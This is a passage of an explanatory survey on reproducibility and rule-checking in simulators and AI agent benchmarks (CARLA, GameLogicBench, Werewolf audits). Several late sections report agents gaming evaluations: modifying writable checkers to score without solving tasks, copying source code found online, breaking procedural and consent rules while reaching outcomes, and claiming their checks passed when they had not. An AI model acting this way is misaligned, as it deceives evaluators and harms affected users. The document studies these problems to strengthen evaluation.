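Here y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and e is the score expected from the two ratings. K sets how far one result can move a rating. Between equally rated players, e is 0.5, so the winner gains 5 points at K = 10 and 20 points at K = 40. A high K makes ratings follow recent results more closely. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses K = 40 for new players, 20 for players who have stayed below 2,400, and 10 for players who have reached 2,400.

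The agent came first at all three values, but the certainty of its lead varied:

| K | Recent games that a rating mainly reflects | Agent's Elo lead | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 40 | +154.4 | +66.4 |
| 20 | about 20 | +136.8 | −6.6 |
| 40 | about 10 | +155.6 | −101.6 |

Straka and colleagues calculated the lower bounds by running 20,000 trials. In each, they drew 62 days at random from the 62 days of play, allowing repeats, and recalculated every rating. The lead exceeded the lower bound in 95% of the trials. Another player was tied with or ahead of the leader in 6% of trials at K = 20 and in 25% at K = 40.

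The negative bound at K = 40 is weak evidence against the agent, since among thousands of players someone will often have a good run of ten games. But K = 10 probably favours the agent, because ratings climb slowly at that setting and it had played far more games than its rivals. The next most active player in the top ten had played 403.

Straka and colleagues report more than 95% confidence in five of six rating settings. That count includes three settings of OpenSkill, a system that tracks the uncertainty of each rating, and covers only the 571 rivals with at least 100 games. They acknowledge choosing such cut-offs after seeing the data. They also let uncertainty grow while a player is inactive, a guess at how the website handles absence. The agent still came first, but the OpenSkill confidence fell from 97.7–99.3% to 65.4–72.2%.

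By 20 September, the agent had beaten the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. These results, together with its first place in all ten weekly standings, are good evidence that it was stronger than any person on the ladder at the time. By the time Straka wrote the walkthrough, other people had built on the released code, and the agent was second.

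## CARLA: identical inputs, different trajectories

Generals.io settles every battle by subtracting whole numbers, so a copy can match the original exactly. CARLA, an open-source simulator for testing self-driving software, uses the Unreal game engine to calculate how cars roll, brake and crash, with many of these calculations running at once. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports deviations of up to 59 centimetres in a car's path when CARLA was given the same inputs 1,000 times. A state log of any one of those runs would still record it accurately, but re-executing its input log could produce a different run.

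### Where the differences come from

Two runs with the same starting state, actions and random draws can still differ if the result also depends on something outside the log, such as how busy the computer is. Chance and colleagues review several ways this can happen.

The first is a variable time step. Many games set the length of each physics step to the time the previous frame took, to keep pace on slow computers. Suppose a car accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared, and at each step the engine updates its speed and then moves it at the new speed. After 0.2 seconds, the car has moved 6 centimetres if the engine took two steps, but 5 centimetres if it took four. A fixed time step removes this problem.

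Thread scheduling is harder to control. An engine divides its work among threads, and the operating system chooses when each one runs. If two threads change things that affect each other, the result can depend on which runs first. Other programs on the same computer can change that order. The debugger rr avoids the problem by running all of a program's threads on a single processor core.

Parallel hardware can also change the order of calculations. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among many cores, and their partial results may arrive in a different order each time.

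Rounding makes the order of additions matter, as it does when a hosted language model's answers vary with batch size. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding errors are repeatable, though people often blame them for such differences. The same additions in the same order give the same slightly wrong answer every time. A different compiler setting, or a move from the main processor to a GPU, can also change the order.

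The last cause concerns pedestrian routes, which CARLA finds with A*, a search method that repeatedly extends the most promising partial route. When two routes look equally good, CARLA appears to choose between them by their order in memory. The choice is repeatable unless something changes the order in which the program adds them.

### Six scenarios at a T-junction

Chance and colleagues tested six scenarios with cars and pedestrians. Three of the scenarios included a collision. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed points 10 centimetres apart, without self-driving software, so an agent's choices could not explain any differences between runs. Variable time steps could not explain them either, because the physics step was always 0.05 seconds. The researchers also ran other programs that kept the processor and GPU up to 95% busy, to imitate demanding simulations.

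They ran each scenario 1,000 times and logged all positions every 0.1 seconds. They set a tolerance of 1 centimetre. A tolerance of a metre could hide the difference between a collision and a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would flag harmless numerical differences.

For each car or pedestrian a and each time t, they calculated σₐ(t), the standard deviation of its position across the repeated runs. Their metric is the largest value:

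max σ = max over all a and t of σₐ(t)

A scenario therefore fails if the position of even one car varies too much at even one moment.

| Scenario | Max σ, all data | Max σ before any collision, at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian, second car nearby | 59 cm | below 10⁻⁹ cm |
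| Two pedestrians, no collision | below 10⁻⁹ cm | below 10⁻⁹ cm |
| Two pedestrians collide | below 10⁻⁹ cm | below 10⁻⁹ cm |

Scenarios in which a car hit something exceeded the tolerance at every load. Scenarios with cars but no collision exceeded it only above about 75% load. Pedestrian-only scenarios always stayed within the tolerance, so tie-breaking in A* evidently did not push them over it.

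When a car hit a pedestrian, the car's path immediately began to vary between runs. The path of the second car, which was not involved in the collision, began to vary about five seconds later, so it is not safe to discard the cars that crashed and trust the rest. The pedestrian's path looked steady only because CARLA removes a pedestrian after a collision.

The researchers also tried to find out why load mattered. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load but didn't eliminate it, so scheduling is probably only part of the explanation. Tying the simulator to one core reduced variation by just 2%. In earlier tests, Unreal's own settings for more deterministic behaviour had made no significant difference.

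Chance and colleagues recommend stopping a test at the first collision and keeping the load at or below 75%. With both limits in place, the largest deviation was 0.98 centimetres, barely within their tolerance. They chose the limits after seeing these results, which came from a single computer, and they advise others to measure their own systems. Stopping at the first collision also prevents an evaluator from learning whether a car stops after a crash or goes on to hit someone else.

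### Three runs in a thousand

In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed to within 10⁻¹³ centimetres, but the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such errors would be 97% in ten repeats, 74% in a hundred, and about 5% in a thousand.

An average would also hide the problem, because three errors of 10 centimetres over 1,000 runs average only 0.03 centimetres. Chance and colleagues therefore used the largest standard deviation across cars, pedestrians and times, but each standard deviation still pools all the runs. Three runs that are 10 centimetres off in the same direction give a standard deviation of only about 0.55 centimetres, which is within the tolerance. To catch them, the metric would need to use the largest distance of any single run from the mean path. Because it pools the runs, a standard deviation of 59 centimetres also means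 that at least one run was 59 centimetres or more from the mean.

*VLG-Drive* (2026) tested driving agents in the HUGSIM simulator. Small differences in GPU calculations changed an agent's first plan by a few centimetres, and later steps amplified the change. A single episode's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, but the mean over all the repeated scenarios moved by only 0.4. The mean is therefore useful for comparing two agents, but not for predicting whether an agent will pass a particular test again.

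*SUV* (2026) reports six evaluations on the driving benchmark NAVSIM that all scored 90.84. That score is an average over 12,146 scenes, so a drop from 100 to 0 in one scene would lower it by only 0.008. The matching scores show that the benchmark result is stable, but they are weaker evidence that every scene came out the same.

### Adding a driver that reacts

The cars in the 2021 experiment followed fixed paths, but a self-driving agent reacts to what it observes, so a small difference can change its next action. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested this in a later version of CARLA for their paper *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran 220 short scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives using a camera and a laser scanner.

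In 96 of the scenarios, or 43.6%, the number of safety violations changed between runs. Software testers call a test flaky when its result changes even though the test and the program have not. Of the 96 flaky scenarios, 46 had three or more different outcomes, so running a test twice would often miss some of the outcomes.

One motorway scenario had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, a neighbouring car accelerated past the agent's car and cut in front of it, causing a severe collision that ended the attempt. In another, the neighbouring car changed lanes while still slightly behind, causing a milder collision, and the agent finished the route. An evaluator who saw only one of these runs could reach the wrong conclusion about the agent's driving.

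Osikowicz and colleagues also looked for the first difference between repeated runs. All 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, which suggests that the usual source is the way CARLA sets up a scenario. Chance and colleagues found close agreement before collisions in their 2021 study, but they were comparing positions. Osikowicz and colleagues compared everything the sensors produced, including camera images, so a slightly different image counted as a divergence even if every car was in the same place.

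The comparison can also miss differences between actions because it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of a list of numbers. Half throttle and full throttle count as the same action if the car is steering straight. Some differences that began with the agent could therefore go unnoticed until they affected the next observation. Osikowicz and colleagues also report that similarity fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but this sounds worse than it is because they multiplied the similarities of about 480 successive observations and actions. An average similarity of 99.5% would be enough to produce that figure.

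Flakiness was measured by counting violations, so it doesn't depend on this measure. The counts for vehicle collisions and driving too slowly varied most, while those for red-light and stop-sign violations hardly changed. A CARLA test may therefore be reliable for one safety rule and unreliable for another. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but the scenarios and the driving agent were also different.

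Collisions can still make identical CARLA runs diverge. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times with the same seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision. This supports the 2021 finding, though five runs of one scenario are little evidence of how often CARLA runs diverge before a collision.

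Bulat and colleagues treat each run as one sample of what might happen. In one test, they narrowed the gap between two parked cars to find the width at which an agent attempts to pass half the time. For the agent TFv6, they estimated 2.82 metres, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.06. Estimating an agent's tendencies this way does not require any single run to be repeatable.

The problem extends beyond CARLA. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studied it in several driving set-ups. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) reports that up to 74% of tests were flaky in some of those set-ups. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 runs with the same settings differed partly because the simulator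 consists of separate programs that don't wait for one another.

Valle and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they cut tests that had exposed a failure down to the parts needed to trigger it, the shorter tests often reproduced the failure more reliably. Removing irrelevant events leaves fewer opportunities for the run to diverge before the failure.

### Precision and accuracy

Chance and colleagues measured only precision, which is how closely repeated runs agree with one another. Accuracy is how closely the runs agree with the target system, such as a real road. Measuring precision can't reveal an error in the engine's rules, as with the robot on the wet floor.

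In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured both in seven robot simulators. They rolled a steel ball down a real ramp into a stack of 27 2-centimetre wooden cubes 16 times, recording where the cubes were after five seconds. They then ran 16 identical copies of the experiment at once in each simulator, and repeated each batch ten times with fixed seeds.

To compare two sets of results, they paired the cubes in one with the cubes in the other so that the total distance was as small as possible, then took the average distance per pair:

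| Simulator | Between repeated batches | Between copies in one batch | From the real cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 0.00 cm | 4.76 cm | 2.52 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 1.39 cm | 0.00 cm | 3.38 cm |
| MJX | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm | 3.97 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 2.15 cm | 4.55 cm | 4.23 cm |
| Genesis | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm | 4.78 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 0.00 cm | 4.21 cm | 5.40 cm |
| Madrona | 11.47 cm | 32.53 cm | 211.60 cm |

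Genesis gave the same result every time but was further from the real cubes than MuJoCo Playground, whose results varied. Isaac Lab also repeated its batches exactly but was off by 5.40 centimetres. It runs on Isaac Sim, which Bulat and colleagues found to be bit-for-bit repeatable in their warehouse-robot tests. In Madrona, the cubes slid much too far because the simulated floor had too little friction.

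These figures come from one experiment, and Zhang and colleagues could only estimate properties such as friction. The accuracy measure compares whole sets of outcomes. If the 16 real trials scattered the cubes differently from one another, a simulator that produced 16 identical runs could not match them perfectly. Some variation between runs can therefore make a simulator more accurate, provided it resembles the real variation.

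In Isaac Lab (middle column), 16 copies with the same starting conditions ended up 4.21 centimetres apart on average, probably because the GPU added numbers in a different order for each. But the batch as a whole gave the same results every time. Re-executing one copy alone might therefore give a different result, even with the right seed and actions, so a log of that copy would also need to record the batch it belonged to.

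### MARL-BattleGrounds: 7,200 games run twice

Exact repetition is possible on parallel hardware. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a game in which two teams of five characters fight on a small map. Nine computer-controlled teams played each other 200 times per pairing, or 7,200 games in total, with 128 games running at once on a single GPU. The researchers ran the tournament twice, using a GPU mode that forces calculations to give the same result each time. All 7,200 games matched across the two runs, with no measurable loss of speed.

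The game does involve fractions, since one character moves 1.3 units per tick and characters can move diagonally. The result therefore supports the argument that rounding is harmless as long as the order of calculations doesn't affect the answer.

Its design also avoids several problems that CARLA has. The engine waits for every agent's action before it moves to the next tick, so a slow computer can't change what happens. The rules involve no chance, and only some agents use random numbers, to choose their actions. The program calculates each number from the tournament's seed, the game, the tick, and the team or agent that needs it. As in Buffalo's scheme for agent-based models, an extra draw in one place doesn't shift the draws elsewhere. Turning on replay recording didn't change any game, whereas a puff of dust changed the outcome in the toy example.

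The agents in the tournament also ran on the same GPU as the game, as part of the same compiled code. Using a language model on a company's server would bring back variation, so its answers would have to be logged. Even without one, Hawili and colleagues promise exact replay only on the same GPU model with the same software, so the log should record the GPU model and software along with the seed.

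## GameLogicBench: checking rules at every tick

Even when a run repeats exactly, as in MARL-BattleGrounds, an evaluator still has to decide whether the behaviour was correct. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that addresses this problem for coding agents, language-model agents that write and edit software. Each agent adds a missing mechanic to a game built with Godot, an open-source game engine. A checker then runs the game with the agent's code and tests the rules at every tick, because a game can break a rule midway and still end in a valid state.

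The language model is not used in that run. The agent has already submitted an ordinary program, so repeating the result doesn't require stored model answers. The same code, scenario and seed give the same verdict as long as the engine and checker don't change.

### The tasks

The benchmark has 72 tasks of three kinds. The last column shows how many the best agent solved.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Average lines of code in the game | Average lines in a correct solution | Solved by the best agent |
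|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanic in a small game | 21 | 316 | 63 | 13 |
| Several interacting mechanics in a small game | 28 | 421 | 136 | 15 |
| A mechanic inside a real project | 23 | 17,599 | 316 | 10 |

In one of the small tasks, the code steers an enemy across a walled arena. The enemy must reach its goal in time without touching a wall. Its final position shows whether it reached the goal, but not whether it touched a wall on the way.

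In another task, the code controls a guard that watches for intruders and reports which one it is chasing. The code receives every intruder's true position from the engine state, including those behind towers. It has to work out which intruders the guard could see and act only on that information, so it must not report a chase after a hidden one.

A third task is to rebuild the character movement code in a real project. One rule is that gravity does not affect the character for the first 0.1 seconds (six ticks at 60 ticks a second) after it leaves the ground, so that stepping off a low ledge feels solid. A program that breaks this rule may still leave the character standing in the right place a moment later.

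### How the checker reaches a verdict

Each task has a public example scenario that the agent can run while it works. The task description explains that the game lays out its world differently each time but doesn't list the other scenarios. In the character task, for example, the character approaches a step from one side in the public scenario. In a hidden scenario, the character comes from the opposite side and later meets a wall too tall to climb.

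Each scenario's structure, including its layout and events, is fixed in advance. A seed then sets the numbers within ranges that keep the task solvable. The 403 scenarios give 1,451 test cases, between 10 and 38 per task.

The engine advances by a fixed time step, which avoids one of the problems Chance and colleagues described in driving simulators. Thread scheduling was still a problem, as it was in those simulators. When Godot rebuilt its map of walkable areas on a separate thread, the same command took two, three or four ticks to have an effect. With that setting turned off, it always took one. Che and colleagues required three bit-identical runs of every task and dropped any project they could not make repeatable.

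The checker also varies how the game calls the submitted code, in ways the task description allows. It may make several calls in the same tick or lengthen the time step. Suppose an ability should take half a second to recharge, and the code waits 30 ticks instead of measuring time. That works at 60 ticks a second, but if each tick covers twice as much time, the ability takes a full second to recharge.

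An assertion is a condition that the checker tests against the engine state or the history of events. The benchmark's main assertions take a few forms:

- A value has one correct answer. For example, a shot must affect the target that was locked when it was fired.
- Events have one legal order, such as the phases of a turn.
- A quantity stays constant, such as the total in a shared store of resources.
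- A change reverses exactly, so a temporary bonus leaves no trace when it ends.

The construction rules discourage thresholds such as "no more than five enemies get through", because failing one doesn't show which rule the code broke. Thresholds can still serve as minimum requirements, such as the requirement that the guard patrol at least 34% of its platform.

Straka and colleagues could compare their copy of Generals.io with the original cell by cell because there was only one correct board. A game mechanic can have several correct versions, which may break ties differently or process objects in a different order. Che and colleagues therefore compared submissions with the original code only while developing the assertions. Scoring by that comparison would have failed correct programs for harmless differences.

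No language model takes part in the scoring. Other game benchmarks have a model watch a video of the game, but a video may not show that a rule was broken. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game that displays spikes correctly but lets the player walk through them unharmed. The paper compares both methods with human judgments of behaviours in 100 games built by agents. Checks of the engine state reached a balanced accuracy of 92.59%, against 78.41% for a model that watched video. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of working behaviours that a checker accepts and the share of faulty ones that it rejects.

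### A run that breaks a rule midway

In this invented example, a carrier takes 4 coins from chest A to chest B. The coins should leave A when the carrier picks them up and enter B when the carrier arrives two ticks later. Each entry gives the number of coins in A, with the carrier, and in B.

| Tick | Event | Correct program | Late program | Early program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
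| 1 | Carrier picks up 4 coins | 6, 4, 0 | 10, 4, 0 | 6, 0, 4 |
| 2 | Carrier walks | 6, 4, 0 | 10, 4, 0 | 6, 0, 4 |
| 3 | Carrier arrives | 6, 0, 4 | 6, 0, 4 | 6, 0, 4 |

All three programs finish in the same valid state, so a check at tick 3 passes them all. The late program doesn't subtract the coins from A until they reach B, so 14 coins exist at ticks 1 and 2. An assertion that the total is always 10 fails at tick 1 of that program's run.

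The early program pays the coins into B as soon as the carrier picks them up. Its total is 10 at every tick, so the program passes that assertion even though the checker looks at every state. To catch the error, the checker also needs an assertion that B gains coins only after the carrier arrives.

The late program's mistake can also produce a wrong final state. Suppose a second carrier requests 8 coins at tick 2. The correct program rejects the request because A has only 6 left. The late program accepts it because A's recorded balance is still 10, and after both deliveries A holds minus 2 coins and B holds 12. The total is still 10, but checking the final state for negative balances would detect the error.

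### What weaker checks let through

Che and colleagues measured how much the checks during the run and the hidden scenarios each contributed. On 36 of the tasks, they used two weakened checkers to rescore all the agents' submissions and 666 deliberately broken programs, each missing one required capability. The first checker kept every scenario but tested only the final state, while the second tested every tick but used only the public scenario.

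| Effect of the weaker checker | Final state only | Public scenario only |
|---|---|---|
| Broken programs that passed | 236 of 666 | 508 of 666 |
| Tasks on which at least one broken program passed | 34 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Failing submissions that became passes | 64 of 488 | 418 of 488 |
| Rise in the average solve rate | 8.9 points | 58.1 points |

With 20 agents and 36 tasks, these figures imply that the average solve rate would rise from about 32% to 41% if the benchmark checked only the final state, and to about 90% if it ran only the public scenario. The hidden scenarios therefore affected the agents' scores far more than the checks during the run did.

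This is partly because the public scenario is deliberately easy and agents could test their code on it. A single difficult hidden scenario would probably have caught more errors. The result also doesn't show how good an end-state check can be, because the weakened checker was cut down from one designed to look at every tick. Someone with only the final state to check might have written more assertions about it.

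The final-state checker missed 35% of the deliberately broken programs but only 13% of the failing submissions. Agents' real mistakes were evidently more likely to show up in the final state, so the 35% figure overstates how often such a checker would miss failures in practice.

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap in games made with Unreal, the engine that CARLA uses. In a network game, the server and each player's program keep separate copies of the game world. Sixty-four submissions passed every test that covered a single copy but failed tests on a player's copy. For example, the server may hold the right value for a player's health while another player's copy never receives it.

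### Correct outcomes reached by breaking rules

The same problem arises outside games. Tests of tool-using agents often check only the final contents of a database, as AppWorld does for a set of mock everyday apps. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 runs they lacked a necessary permission, and most permission failures in the benchmark concerned the patient's consent.

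*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success". About 27% of GPT-5's successes on simulated customer-service tasks were corrupt, compared with 76% to 78% of a Mistral model's. A ranking based only on outcomes can therefore favour an agent that often breaks the rules.

However, the size of the gap depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect end-state score, and found a procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). One rule prohibited the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and the agent broke it 449 times across all the Claude runs. Breaking that rule may matter to the software around the agent, but it is much less serious than acting without consent, and the 83% figure does not distinguish between the two.

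### Testing the checker with broken programs

A checker can itself have errors. It may accept wrong behaviour, or reject correct behaviour because its designers had one particular solution in mind. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by 93 developers of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions. A selection of 500 tasks passed the review, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

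Che and colleagues tested each checker with programs whose correct verdict they already knew. A correct solution had to pass every test case with some margin, so that the verdict didn't depend on the exact tolerance. A second program with the same behaviour but different code also had to pass. For some of the real projects, the correct solution was the original code, which makes it less likely that the checker accepts only its designers' approach.

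Other programs each had to fail at least one scenario. One contained mistakes that an experienced programmer who didn't understand the mechanic might make, such as planning a route once and never updating it. The rest were mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one deliberate fault each. If a mutant passed every scenario, the builders either added an assertion or recorded why the task description allowed its behaviour.

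To find out whether testing the checkers with mutants was worthwhile, Che and colleagues went back to the checkers from before that testing. On the same 36 tasks, 127 of the 666 broken programs passed, which exposed 24 missing checks in 19 tasks. The engine had the complete state at every tick in all of these runs, but the programs passed because nobody had written an assertion for what they did wrong, as with the early program and its coins.

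Repairing the checkers had little effect on the agents' results. Che and colleagues compared outcomes for nine models, each in two set-ups, and only three passes became failures. If every model attempted every task in both set-ups, that is three out of 648 outcomes. Their conclusion that the gaps were large enough to change benchmark outcomes is true, but three changes would hardly affect a ranking.

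Missing checks could matter more if developers use the checker to train agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that improves itself by raising its score will exploit any flaw in the scoring program. A fault that few agents produce by accident could then become common.

Mutants also have a weakness, since the people or agents who write them tend to think of the same faults as the checker's designers. In GameLogicBench, the same AI agent built a task's checker and its mutants, although another agent reran everything and people reviewed the result. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes a test suite that had passed the usual test of accepting correct code and rejecting broken code. When a reader who had not designed the test cases specified ten new faults, the suite caught only five. Ten faults in one artificial system are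 a small sample, but the result is a good reason to have an outsider write some of the mutants.

*VerifierBench* (2026) reverses GameLogicBench's approach by altering the checker and seeing whether any test case gets a different verdict. It reports that the test cases detected every alteration in all 222 of its tasks, but this was a requirement for including a task rather than a finding.

The agent must also be unable to modify the checker. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official checkers ran in an environment the agent could modify. GameLogicBench runs its checker in a separate environment and copies its own files over the agent's project last, so the agent's changes to the game or the assertions have no effect. The submitted code still runs inside the game, where it could start its own timer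 and act outside its turn. The checker checks for this, but it doesn't protect against code that alters its internals while the game runs.

### Results

Che and colleagues tested 20 combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the Claude Code scaffold did best, solving 38 of the 72 tasks (52.78%). The scaffold made a large difference. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max solved 44.44% of the tasks with Claude Code and 26.39% with Codex.

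In 74.3% of the failed scenarios, the submitted program ran but broke a rule. The agents had plenty of chances to test their work, and they started the engine at least once in 99% of sessions. They mainly struggled to keep the behaviour correct in situations missing from the public scenario.

The checker gives the same result whenever it tests the same program, but the agent may write a different program on its next attempt. In three attempts at the full set with Claude Code, Qwen 3.8 Max solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once but only 27.78% all three times. Its overall score varied between attempts with a standard deviation of about four points, so small differences in a ranking based on one attempt mean little.

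It's also impossible to tell from the engine's record where the code came from. Che and colleagues gave five of the combinations internet access on the tasks from real projects, and four of them found the original source code. Their scores went up, and some had copied the code, according to their session logs. The main results come from sessions without internet access.

The nearest results for newer models come from another benchmark, *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents repaired or wrote modifications for 12 released games, such as Minecraft and Stardew Valley, and the code was tested inside the running games. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.0% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 61.0%. The tasks are too different to show how much these models would improve on 52.78%, especially as the agents could not run the games while they worked. In at least 31% of the unsuccessful attempts,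 the agent reported that its own checks had passed.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Che and colleagues rejected any mechanic whose correctness depends on how it looks or feels, such as whether the controls are pleasant or the pacing is comfortable. They also left out art, the amount of content and the overall experience of playing. All the games use Godot. Unlike GameEngineBench, GameLogicBench has no tasks that test whether the computers in a network game stay in sync.

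GameLogicBench started with about 200 ideas. Of these, 122 became working tasks that passed automated review, and human reviewers accepted 72. The solve rate therefore applies to mechanics that someone could test precisely and repeatably. Game programmers also work on mechanics with no single right answer, and agents may be better or worse at those.

In *SWE-Game*, Chen and colleagues fill part of this gap by having a model score recorded gameplay for its appearance and for how clearly it guides the player. Across 200 clips, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings, which is good agreement for a question of taste. However, the model can't judge from a clip how the controls feel. Its scores make up 15% of the total for tasks in which the agent builds a game.

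## Werewolf: what a log shows of beliefs and lies

Werewolf is a party game in which a few players secretly belong to a team of werewolves, and the others try to find and eliminate them. The engine can log every vote and every word, but it cannot directly record what a player believed or whether a false statement was a lie. For *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), Gao, Yang and colleagues had language-model agents play 1,080 games while a separate program estimated each player's role. When the agents could read these estimates, the side opposing the werewolves won almost twice as often, but the researchers could not establish why, even with a detailed record of every game.

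### Keeping the roles secret

Each game has nine players: three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter. At night, the werewolves choose a victim and the seer secretly checks whether one player is a werewolf. The witch learns whom the werewolves attacked and may save that player or poison someone. By day, the players speak in turn and vote on whom to exile. When the hunter leaves the game, he or she can sometimes shoot another player. The good side wins by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the good side in number.

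Only the engine holds the full list of roles. Before each decision, a program assembles the agent's observation from public events, the private events its role may see, the list of living players and the legal actions. The program passes this observation as plain data, so the agent cannot query the engine for the roles.

The audit would be unreliable if an agent had seen the list of werewolves. A vote against a werewolf is evidence of good reasoning only if the agent had to work out who the werewolves were, but the event log would contain the same vote either way. If a villager had seen the list, a false accusation could not be an honest mistake.

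Leaks can be common. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in distributed software, the project files at first included later changes to the code. The benchmark's leak detector flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts. After the researchers removed the later changes, it flagged four.

Asking a model to keep the secrets would be risky. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested models that write instructions for other agents and found that they often passed on information meant for a different role. GPT-5.5's overall leakage rate was 49.1%. Code can leak secrets too. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes a way to save computation by reusing a model's internal encoding of a message. If the model had private text in its context when it encoded the message, some of that information can reach the next agent, even though the message in the log doesn't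 show it.

Gao and colleagues tested their isolation code automatically. They also report that no role leaks got past the filter on agents' answers, but this isn't evidence about what the agents received.

### Events, decisions and estimates

The audit keeps three records of each game, including an event log and a decision trace. The event log contains speeches, votes, night actions, deaths and private observations. The decision trace shows how each action came about, including the agent's role, a summary of its input, the action the software extracted and any retries. If the model's answer is unusable, the software substitutes a legal action and marks the substitution. Marking substitutions avoids the problem in *Replayable Financial Agents*, where defaults looked like decisions. In the main 200 games with estimates, the software substituted 28 of 11,724 decisions.

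The third record holds snapshots of the estimates. For each observer, a program gives every other player a probability of being a werewolf, a seer and so on. It uses only events that the observer could see, and updates each probability p as follows:

logit(new p) = logit(old p) + w × d × c, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here w is the weight of that type of event, d is the direction in which it points for the role in question, and c is the observer's trust in the source. Suppose a player has a 30% chance of being a werewolf, and someone makes an accusation with w = 1 and d = 1. If the accuser's credibility is 0.8, the probability rises to about 49%. If it is 0.2, the probability rises to only 34%. (These numbers are invented, and ignore any rescaling across roles.)

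Gao and colleagues chose the factors by hand, so the estimates are not exact probabilities. But an evaluator can trace each change in an estimate to an event.

### When an agent departs from the estimate

The software flags a gap when an agent's action doesn't target the player ranked highest in the estimate. Suppose player 3 has an estimated 41% chance of being a werewolf, player 5 has a 39% chance, and a villager votes for player 5. The software flags this vote even though the two chances are nearly equal. If they were 85% and 10%, the vote would deserve a closer look.

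Even then, the choice might not be a mistake, because the villager may have noticed something in the conversation that the estimate missed. A werewolf may vote against a teammate to look innocent, or protect a teammate whom its own estimate correctly ranks as a werewolf. After the game, an evaluator can use the true roles to judge whether the choice helped, but a good choice can still turn out badly. Gao and colleagues describe harmful, justified and strategic gaps but do not count how many of each occurred.

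### A higher win rate with an unknown cause

The main results come from four conditions. The last column gives the share of relevant actions that exactly matched the top-ranked target.

| Who could read the estimates | Games | Good side's win rate | Actions matching the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 0.390 | 0.207 |
| Good side only | 150 | 0.253 | 0.370 |
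| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 | 0.092 |

The first two conditions used the same 200 seeds. On 58 seeds, the good side won only when everyone had estimates, and on 21 it won only when nobody did. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but its size is less certain, because 100 more games with estimates, run under a heavier computing load, gave a win rate of 0.300.

The low match rate of 21% is hard to interpret. A werewolf's estimate includes its knowledge of who its teammates are, so following its top suspicion would often mean attacking its own side. This probably explains much of the 9% rate in the werewolves-only games, and it would also lower the rate when everyone has estimates. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, advise evaluators to report a chance level beside any such figure. A random vote would match the top suspect 12.5% of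 the time among eight other players and 25% among four. The good side's 37% therefore needs a chance level calculated from the number of possible targets at each decision.

The good side won about 47 of 150 games when only the werewolves had estimates and 38 of 150 when only the good side did. Chance could easily produce a difference of nine games, so this is weak evidence that giving estimates to the werewolves was better for the good side. But it also doesn't support the idea that the estimates worked simply by helping their readers identify werewolves, because they should then have helped the good side most when only the good side had them.

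One visible change was that the witch poisoned fewer members of the good side. Without estimates, the witch used poison in 29 games, and the victim was on the good side in 22 of them. With estimates, the witch used poison in 11 games, and the victim was on the good side in four. Even if avoiding each of these 18 mistakes had turned a loss into a win, that would account for fewer than half of the 37 additional wins.

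The comparison is reasonable evidence that adding the estimates to the prompts raised the win rate, but it doesn't establish that the information in the estimates helped the agents. The extra section may have made agents more cautious, for example, or changed how werewolves spoke. The baseline may also have been unusually weak, because its prompt included instructions about using estimates but no estimates. On the other hand, an estimate can help an agent rule out several suspects without determining its final choice, and the match rate wouldn't reflect this.

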